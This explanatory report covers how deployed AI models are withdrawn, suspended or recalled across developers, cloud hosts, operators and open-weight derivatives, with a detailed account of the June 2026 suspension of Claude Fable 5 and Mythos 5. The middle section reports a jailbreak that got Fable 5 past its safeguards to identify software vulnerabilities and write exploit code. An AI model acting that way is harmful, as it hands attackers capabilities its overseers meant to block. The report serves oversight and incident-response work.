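# Withdrawing a deployed AI model from every operator after a serious incident

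## What does withdrawing an AI model involve?

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or restricting its use after its developer has released it. Developers routinely retire old models, usually with notice. After a serious incident, there may be no time for notice, and the model is probably already running on many computers that belong to several organisations, inside products whose users have never heard of it. Whether anyone can stop all of these uses depends largely on who holds a copy of the model.

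### Weights and copies

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release advanced models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The resulting weights are files, though, and copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

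A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so users never hold them. Users reach the model over a network, through either a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and training code. (The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.) The missing data and code hardly matter for a withdrawal, since the weights are enough to run the model. Tse and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of open release that a developer can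 release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

People also change the models they obtain. Fine-tuning trains a model further, typically on a much smaller dataset, to suit it to a particular job such as answering medical questions. It typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to earlier work cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this can be as simple as choosing the proportions, on a home computer that may not need a graphics processor. Roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard came from merging when that work appeared.

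Any such change produces a derivative, which has its own weights in its own files, so deleting the original does not affect it.

### From developer to end user

Withdrawing an AI model mainly involves four roles. The developer trains the original model. A host, which may be a cloud company or a model-sharing platform, runs the model or stores its weights for others. An operator uses the model in its own product or service, and end users use that product or service. Fine-tuners, who train the model further for their own purposes, can appear at almost any point in this chain.

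Some researchers divide the participants into more categories. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of actor, including data suppliers and app stores, while Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) identify six roles in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. Both groups note that one company can have several roles. OpenAI, for instance, develops the GPT models and also runs a store for applications built on them.

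Several organisations can each control part of an ordinary customer-service chatbot. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives an example in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a client company adds safety filters and its own business knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the recipient, a person affected by the system's action who had no part in producing it, and concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains also lack the modularity and the equivalent of spare parts that make it easy in other industries to isolate a failure and correct it.

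That may be too gloomy for the simplest arrangements. How gloomy to be depends on the route by which the model reached its users.

### One model, four routes

Suppose a company called Arden trains a language model called Wren. Arden sells access to Wren, licenses it to a cloud company, and also publishes the weights. (Many developers would stop short of the last step, and for their models the fourth route below opens only if someone steals or leaks the weights.)

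Customers can use Wren most directly through Arden's own service, by sending requests to Arden's computers and getting answers back. Because Arden holds the weights, it can immediately stop answering every request. This remains true where customers have fine-tuned the model, provided they did so on Arden's machines. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data to make assistants for lawyers. In that kind of arrangement, the developer supplies the base model and the computing infrastructure, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. The downstream firm therefore need not hold any weights, and Arden could shut off such derivatives along with Wren itself.

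When a cloud company hosts a model, the developer may need that company to withdraw it. Amazon Web Services offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, the developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the developer's software into deployment accounts, one per developer in each geographic region where Bedrock operates. Amazon's team runs these accounts, and the developers have no access to them, to the service's logs, or to what customers ask and receive. This protects customers' data, as Amazon says, but it also means that if Wren were on Bedrock, Arden could not turn it off itself. Arden would have to get Amazon to do it, and would have to rely on Amazon's word, or some better evidence, that Amazon had done so in every region.

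A single host can supply a developer's model to many organisations. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which Williams and colleagues use as an example, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. This makes withdrawal easier, because one decision by the host reaches every customer, but it also means that they all lose the model at the same time.

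Suppose an airline, as an operator, builds a booking assistant on Wren. The airline holds its own software, its instructions to the model and its customer records, but not the model's weights. Each traveller's question goes to Arden or to the cloud host, and the answer comes back the same way. Two parties can therefore stop the assistant from using Wren. The supplier (Arden or the cloud host) can cut the connection, and the airline can switch to a fallback if it has one. A fallback is another model or a procedure that works without one, such as having staff answer the phone. Travellers can stop using the assistant, but they may not know that it uses Wren.

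The airline may find it hard to switch models. Hopkins and colleagues observe that applications come to depend on the quirks of a particular model and become costly to move to another. In practice, an operator without a tested fallback can only keep using the withdrawn model or suspend its service.

In the last route, a university group downloads Wren's published weights, fine-tunes them on medical text and posts the result as Wren-Med on Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing such models. A hobbyist quantizes Wren-Med so that it runs on a laptop, and posts that version too. A small software firm then downloads the laptop version and builds it into a note-taking tool for clinics, but Arden has never heard of the firm, the hobbyist or the university group.

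When Arden wants Wren withdrawn, it can take down its own download page, and Hugging Face can take down the pages for Wren-Med and the laptop version. Neither step removes the file on the software firm's computers. Only the firm can stop using that file, and it will do so only if it learns of the withdrawal, works out that its note-taking tool is derived from Wren, and chooses to comply. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI wrote for companies that release and host models, asks developers and hosts to adopt policies for recalling a model. It also warns that after an open release, developers will in effect be unable to shut down what others build from the weights.

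| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Arden's own service | Arden | Arden, for every customer at once |
| Cloud host | The host, in accounts closed to Arden; Arden keeps its original | The host, for all of its customers; Arden only through the host |
| Operator's product | Arden or the cloud host, whichever supplies the operator | The supplier; also the operator, for its own product |
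| Downloaded copy, fine-tuned and shared again | Everyone who has downloaded Wren or a derivative | Each holder, for that holder's copy alone |

The clinic tool is invented, but chains like it are common. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its platform in 2025. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used the platform's records to trace the family trees of 1.86 million of them. One tree contains an IBM base model and 146 derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on the platform are of models that, like the laptop version of Wren-Med, have been through at least two rounds of modification.

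The most popular models have far more derivatives. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family had more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 on its platform. Roughly 180 to 210 new ones appeared there each day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's figure may be higher because it includes derivatives on other platforms. Both figures leave out private copies, and a list that was complete on the day of an incident would be missing about 200 derivatives by the next day.

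The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". This is true of all the copies together but less true of any single copy. A cloud company that serves Wren from downloaded weights can switch it off for its customers just as it would a licensed model, and the clinic software firm can delete its file in seconds. It is harder to find everyone who holds a copy and get them to act. Tse and colleagues describe the same difficulty with repairs, since the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everyone, but a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

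### Withdrawal, suspension, recall, deletion

People in the industry use these words loosely. In what follows they have fixed meanings.

Withdrawal is the general term for ending or restricting the use of a deployed model. It can be partial. For example, Arden might block Wren in one country or turn off only its ability to write computer code.

A suspension is a withdrawal intended to be temporary, with a way to return the model to service. The best-known example is the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. During a suspension, the model's weights stay where they are, but the computers running it stop answering requests.

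A recall covers copies that other parties already hold. If Arden only turns off its own service, that is a withdrawal without a recall. Getting the software firm to remove the laptop version from its clinic tool would add a recall. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal" from "recall" differently and defines "operator" much more broadly.

Permanent deletion means erasing the model's weights. It is easy to confuse with withdrawal, but withdrawal seldom requires it, because a model that nobody runs does no harm in storage. Deletion removes the risk that somebody will restart or steal the model, but it also destroys evidence. Investigators will need a copy of Wren to find out why it misbehaved.

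### What can set off a withdrawal

In most policy documents, an "incident" involves harm that has already happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators borrow, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

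A "serious" incident must involve greater harm, such as deaths, grave damage to health or the lasting breakdown of essential services. Some definitions also cover what happened to the model. A California State Assembly document on SB 53, the state's legislation on the most advanced models, lists several kinds of "critical safety incident", including tampering with or stealing a model's weights when this results in death or bodily injury.

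A suspected hazard can also trigger a withdrawal, because a developer or a government may not want to wait until somebody is hurt. Suppose testers find a phrasing that makes Wren give usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and as far as anyone knows, no one else has found it. The OECD would class this as a hazard, meaning a potentially harmful event, rather than an incident. It is probably a serious hazard, which techUK, a British trade association, summarises as an event that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster.

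Withdrawing a model on suspicion alone means that some withdrawals will prove unnecessary, and an airline, for example, will have lost its booking assistant for no reason. But waiting for proof could let a virus infect people whom an earlier withdrawal would have protected. There is no general rule for how much suspicion is enough, though it seems clear that a withdrawal that is quick to reverse can reasonably start on weaker evidence than one that is not.

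### Three tests

One way to judge a withdrawal is by whether it can be undone. To reverse the withdrawal of a hosted model, the provider must have kept the weights and must also restore operators' fine-tuned versions and settings. Even then, operators who have rebuilt their products around another model may not return.

A withdrawal can also be judged by how many copies it reaches. On the hosted routes, Arden and the cloud host each have a list of their own customers. Nobody knows how many downloaded copies exist, so nobody can tell what share of them a recall has reached.

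The remaining test is whether outsiders can check the withdrawal. Anyone with an account can send Wren a request and see that it fails, which proves that public access has ended. But outsiders cannot tell from this whether Arden still runs Wren for its own staff, or whether the cloud host still offers it to a favoured customer.

These tests can conflict. If Arden keeps a copy of Wren so that it can restore the service, outsiders need a way to confirm that the copy is idle. Deleting the copy would make restoring the service impossible, and outsiders would still have to take Arden's word that there was no other copy.

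## What happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, under an order from the US government, it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Most customers did not get them back until July 1. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

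Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

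Fable 5 was on sale through several hosts from the first day. AWS offered it on Bedrock from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm. *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced it for Google Cloud. Microsoft added it to Foundry, its platform for building AI products, and to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. None of these companies let customers download the weights, so Anthropic had no downloaded copies to recover, and the case is no guide to withdrawing an open-weight model. Operators had also had only three days to build on Fable 5. A model in service for a year would have had many more products depending on it.

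### The order

The events began when researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. The jailbreak led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might use).

Accounts of what happened between the report and the order come mostly from the administration. Officials say Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull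 Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic mentions no such requests in its two main statements on the affair.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

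Anthropic chose to turn the models off for everyone, although the order did not bar American customers from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking other countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in Seattle. An account in an American company's name does not show which employee is using it.

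The company might have chosen differently with more time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports the company's position that it could not block only foreign persons on short notice. A developer that had already checked its customers' identities might have kept part of the service running.

### One night down the chain

Anthropic first had to tell its customers. IsDown's copy of the notice on Anthropic's status page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timestamped 00:50 on June 13. The timestamp appears to be in UTC, which would mean the notice went up at 8:50pm Eastern on June 12, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived.

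AWS posted its own notice at about 9:26pm, according to the timestamp in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", and that every other model still worked. Unusually for Bedrock, AWS required Fable 5 customers to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic could therefore see traffic that developers on Bedrock normally can't, but it still relied on AWS to shut the model off, as the notice's wording suggests.

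AWS had strong reasons to cooperate, because the order was legally binding and Amazon's own researchers had found the bypass. The speed of the withdrawal that evening is therefore weak evidence of how a host would act if it doubted the warning or if a large customer were urging it to wait.

The news took longer to reach companies further down the chain. APIYI, which resells access to models, was getting Fable 5 through Bedrock. At 10:25pm Eastern, an hour after AWS's notice, APIYI told its customers in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) that it was pausing supply because AWS had done so.

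Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes customers' requests on to AI models, was slower to report the problem. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's incident log, the company acknowledged at 4:25am Eastern on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 were failing, more than seven and a half hours after Anthropic posted its status notice. Until then, a developer who relied on Netlify for news could have mistaken the failures for a bug in their own code.

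Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

Less is documented about the other two big cloud providers. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, reported that access through Microsoft's services ended in the same way as access through Amazon's. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's launch on June 9 but not its suspension, so an operator who used them to track changes would not have learned from them that the model was gone.

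Anyone could confirm that the public routes were closed. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes a monitor that sent requests every five minutes to Anthropic's service and to OpenRouter, which relays requests to many models. The monitor showed Fable 5 as still offline. It could not have detected any use inside Anthropic, whose American staff could still run both models under the order.

### What operators saw

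Operators got no advance notice. Paying companies lost access to Fable 5 at the same moment as free users, as The State of AI reported, and sessions already running stopped with errors. By comparison, Google Cloud announced on July 8 that it would retire the Grok 4.1 models on August 20, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). That gave customers six weeks to move, and Google Cloud also listed replacements and described the error they would get if they did nothing.

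Those errors could be misleading. After the software had tried three times, APIYI's customers got a message from Bedrock about an "unexpected error", with a suggestion to try again. A programmer would reasonably take this for a temporary fault at Amazon, and an automatic system built to wait and retry would handle it as one. Nothing in the message indicated that AWS had withdrawn the model on purpose, so operators had to find that out from a status page, a reseller's notice or the news.

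For most of them the obvious fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still on sale. AWS and APIYI both pointed customers to it. The State of AI reported that new requests went to a weaker model automatically, but this evidently didn't happen on every route, since APIYI's customers got errors. Opus 4.8 was an unusually convenient substitute because it came from the same supplier under the same account, and it had answered prompts blocked by Fable 5's safeguards from the start. Microsoft even widened its Claude offering during the suspension, making Claude in Foundry generally available on June 29, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). If the order had covered every Claude model, operators would have had a much harder time because they would have needed to find another supplier overnight.

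Even so, operators who had bought Fable 5 for long tasks had no equivalent Claude model to move to. AWS had promoted it for long tasks that earlier models could not sustain. The loss was probably worse for the Glasswing partners, who used Mythos 5 for defence. Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Axios reported that the removal of Mythos 5 had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

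Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology startup, made the most detailed complaint of any operator. It sued the US government on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion told the court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, so part of its team would have lost the model even if Anthropic had managed to sort users by nationality.

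It is hard to know how much weight to give Legion's claim that the model had become integral to its business. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* put the model's time on the market at a little over three days, which is very little time for a company to become dependent on it. Legion may have rebuilt its product that fast, or its lawyers may have overstated its dependence to show harm. No court decided, because Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

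### The dispute over the evidence

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. It understood from officials that their real concern was the jailbreak, but said on June 12 that they had given it only verbal evidence of this.

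The two concerns are connected because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anyone who could reliably get past those safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, whatever country they worked for. The disagreement was over whether the Amazon researchers had come anywhere near doing that.

Anthropic's first statement described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic also said that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. If so, the case was at most a hazard in the OECD's terms, not an incident, and the withdrawal was made on suspicion.

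Anthropic's second account, on June 30, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards block only because Anthropic had deliberately set them to refuse many requests that are probably harmless.

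If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep the reported abilities from anyone, because the other models stayed on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own product while trying to get an order lifted. The tests also measure only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a patient attacker might get more by developing the same technique. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos 5 and that no tester has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, but it expects someone to find one eventually.

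Freifeld reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter on June 14 and asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If so, officials changed their minds within three days of the launch.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the government's decision at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked who had done this analysis, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards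 and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre for AI models.

CAISI's reported view favours Anthropic, which is awkward for the government. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not CAISI's own publication, and even very strong safeguards can have a flaw. But the press accounts of Lutnick's letter and the hearing include no technical finding that contradicts Anthropic's tests. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular bypass. Officials have not disclosed enough to show whether the government knew something more.

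### The new classifier

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards anyway, working with the government to train an improved classifier that recognises and blocks the behaviour in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notification and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a bypass that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

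The drawback of the improvement is that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic published no rate for these false alarms, so it is difficult to judge whether the improvement justifies them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the model's return some users complained it had become worse, with coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. False alarms may explain these complaints. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier over the following weeks.

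Fable 5 was slightly different for operators when it came back. A company that had tested its coding product on June 11 could not assume that Fable 5 would still answer the same requests in July, because some would now go to Opus 4.8.

### Back in stages

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations. Bove puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so Anthropic no longer had to check individuals' nationalities, only whether a customer was on the list. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

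Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models but did not say what had changed. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. The model had been off for more than 18 days, about six times as long as it had been on sale.

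The cloud hosts had to restore Fable 5 separately, and Anthropic promised only that they would do so as quickly as possible. Amazon had restored access through Bedrock by 2:50am Eastern on July 1 (3:50pm in Japan), when the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod sent the model a request and got an answer. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that Bedrock now listed the model in five regions, up from two, but no longer in Stockholm, one of the original two.

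Other routes into Bedrock were still failing. Classmethod tried the "global" version of the model's address and got the same "unexpected error" that APIYI's customers had seen on the night of the shutdown. It also tried Mantle, a newer Bedrock entry point, and got a reply that the model did not exist. The sample code in AWS's launch post used these two routes, so an operator who had copied it in June might well have concluded on the morning of July 1 that Fable 5 was still suspended. Classmethod tested from a single account in the first hours and had not tried Mantle before the shutdown, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the suspension.

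GitHub (2026) announced on July 1 that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot. At about the time the controls ended, Google Cloud told developers on its forum that the model would be "returning soon". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers followed soon after July 1, but gives no date. Google's release notes up to mid-August have no entry for the return.

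| Where operators got Fable 5 | First notice of the suspension (Eastern time) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | June 12, about 8:50pm | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | June 12, about 9:26pm | By 2:50am on July 1, on at least one route |
| Google Cloud | None in its release notes | Soon after July 1 |
| Microsoft Foundry | No time reported | Soon after July 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | No time reported | July 1 |
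| APIYI, through Bedrock | June 12, 10:25pm | No date given; APIYI promised to resume when its source did |
| Netlify's gateway | June 13, 4:25am | No date given |

Netlify marked the Fable 5 incident as "resolved" in its log on June 15, although the model stayed offline everywhere for another two weeks. Presumably Netlify meant that it had nothing left to fix on its side. But an operator whose software used that log to decide when to resume service would have sent its customers back to a model that was still offline.

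## How is a hosted model cut off for every operator?

The companies that run a hosted model such as Fable 5 can cut it off by no longer answering requests, which is technically simple. It is harder to close every route to the model at once, including operators' backups, and to leave hospitals and other vulnerable customers with a safe alternative.

### Options short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a toolkit for developers who discover that a released model is dangerous. It defines a deployment correction as any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, and describes five kinds: limits on who can use the model, how often they can use it, what it can do and what it can be used for, and shutdown. The proposal covers only models that users reach through an API or something similar. Events have since tested several of its ideas.

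The developer can limit who uses the model by blocking particular people or groups, or by blocking everyone who is not on an approved list. The June 2026 order against foreign nationals was a limit of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues had foreseen part of the difficulty in applying it, noting that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but not the people who use those customers' products.

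Frequency limits cap how many prompts can be sent per hour, how many users can have access, or how many applications customers can build on the model. They are useful against harms that require many outputs, such as mass-produced misinformation. They would do little about instructions for growing a virus, because an attacker needs those only once.

Limits on capabilities include filtering dangerous answers, preventing customers from fine-tuning the model, and restricting how far it can act on its own. Practice has probably changed most in this area since the 2023 proposal, in which filters only stop a dangerous answer. Fable 5's safeguards can also hand the blocked request to another model in the same conversation. According to Anthropic, blocked biology and chemistry requests may go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The safeguards also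 check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

A developer might limit how the model is used, for instance by forbidding customers to put it in self-driving cars or by stopping it from browsing the web. A ban on high-stakes uses depends on the developer knowing what its customers have built, which is hard when they get the model through a reseller.

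Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review approves. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to do any of this once many products relied on a model. Their examples were easy cases because the models were withdrawn so quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. The shutdown of Fable 5 didn't test their worry either, because it came just as soon after launch and under a legal order.

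### Closing every route

Before Arden can withdraw Wren completely, from both its own service and its cloud host, someone needs the authority to make that decision, possibly in the middle of the night. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at 1am. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5am the security team has decided that this is a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader checks the company's written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

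The three researchers do not say who should hold this power in a real company, but they mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. A company that gives the power to more people can act faster but should expect more false alarms. A company may also have little time to deliberate. Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June order, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*.

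Once Arden decides to withdraw Wren, it blocks the model's identifier, the name in each software request that specifies which model to use. A model can have several identifiers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, for example, lists both "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" and the undated "claude-opus-4-5" for the same model. Arden has to block all of Wren's identifiers, along with any general label, such as "latest", that currently points to Wren.

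Arden must also choose what error customers will see. On both Anthropic's API and Microsoft's platform, a request to a retired model returns error 404, "not found", which a programmer could mistake for a typo. LLM Gateway, which resells access to models, gave a clearer error when it suspended Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter with its supplier. It returned error 410, "gone", with a message saying the model was no longer available. It also stopped its software from choosing Fable 5 as a fallback for other models.

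Arden could also revoke customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify their software. This is usually unnecessary in a full withdrawal, and it also cuts customers off from Arden's other models. Keys matter more when Arden leaves Wren open to a few approved customers, because attackers then have a reason to steal those customers' keys. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because of this risk.

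Arden needs to notify the cloud host before the block takes effect, or at the same moment. To know whom to call, Arden needs an up-to-date record of who runs each route, because a service's brand doesn't reliably show who operates it. Anthropic itself operates the Claude models on Microsoft Foundry, one of the two Claude services on Google Cloud, and Claude Platform on AWS. Google operates the other Google Cloud service. Amazon operates Bedrock, and AWS tells customers to choose it if they want Amazon to run the model. An AWS customer may therefore be using machines that Anthropic can switch off directly or machines that only Amazon can switch off.

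A customer's contract may not be with the company that hosts the model. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's Vertex AI platform, customers contracted with Anthropic, although Google hosted and managed the service.

If the host acts late, operators' own backups can keep the model in use. Neural Inverse, a maker of programming tools, reported in *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026) that it moved all its traffic to Claude on Bedrock when an outage hit Anthropic's API on June 2, 2026. Anthropic tells customers that they can switch between platforms like this. Switching is a sensible protection against outages, but during a withdrawal it would move requests from the route that Arden had closed to one that the host had not closed yet, and the operator might not notice.

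An agent is software that repeatedly calls a model to get its next step and then carries out that step. Blocking Wren stops an agent at its next call, but does not stop a data transfer the agent has already started or repair a database the agent has half changed. If Arden runs agents on its own machines, it should stop the surrounding software as well as the model. Operators have to check their own agents for unfinished work.

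Arden should record when it closed each route, and operators should record when they closed theirs. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when access ended and which substitute they used. Operators can also check their usage records for forgotten programs that called the model. Anthropic, for example, lets customers download their usage by key and model, so they can see which keys were used to call it.

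### Fine-tuned versions

Arden can easily find the versions of Wren that customers fine-tuned on its platform, because it issued an identifier for each one. Blocking only Wren's own identifier may therefore not stop them. But hosted services commonly store a fine-tuned version as a small file of adjustments to the base model. Versions stored this way cannot run without Wren's weights, so Arden can stop them all by taking Wren off the servers. If Arden instead keeps a full copy of the model for each customer, it can use its list of identifiers to find and remove every copy.

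OpenAI follows this approach for ordinary retirements, shutting down fine-tuned versions on the same date as their base model. Customers still have their training data but must fine-tune another model, which may be impossible with the same supplier. OpenAI's self-serve customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027.

A host that holds the weights under contract may follow a different shutdown schedule from the developer's. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, but Microsoft has told customers that their fine-tuned copies of that version can run on its platform until March 31, eleven weeks longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, but Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists August 23 as the shutdown date on Google's platform. These are routine retirements, and the extra months are a convenience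 to customers. After a serious incident, even a few days' gap could defeat the purpose of the withdrawal.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers require any partner holding the weights to comply with their corrections. At least one current arrangement is close to this, since AWS's *Model lifecycle* specifies that GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model on Bedrock, follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance.

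Arden should also look for private exceptions. AWS lets a customer keep using a retired model by private arrangement with the model's developer, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for the same purpose. A customer with such a deal could be the last one still running Wren, and a public notice about the ordinary service might not cover that customer.

### What suppliers promise

Developers and hosts normally promise weeks or months of notice before retiring a model. These are the current terms of two developers and two hosts. Databricks is a data company that also serves other developers' models.

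| Supplier | Normal notice | When a model has to go sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Its commercial terms allow suspension on several grounds |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants; previews may get only 2 weeks | Notice can be shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
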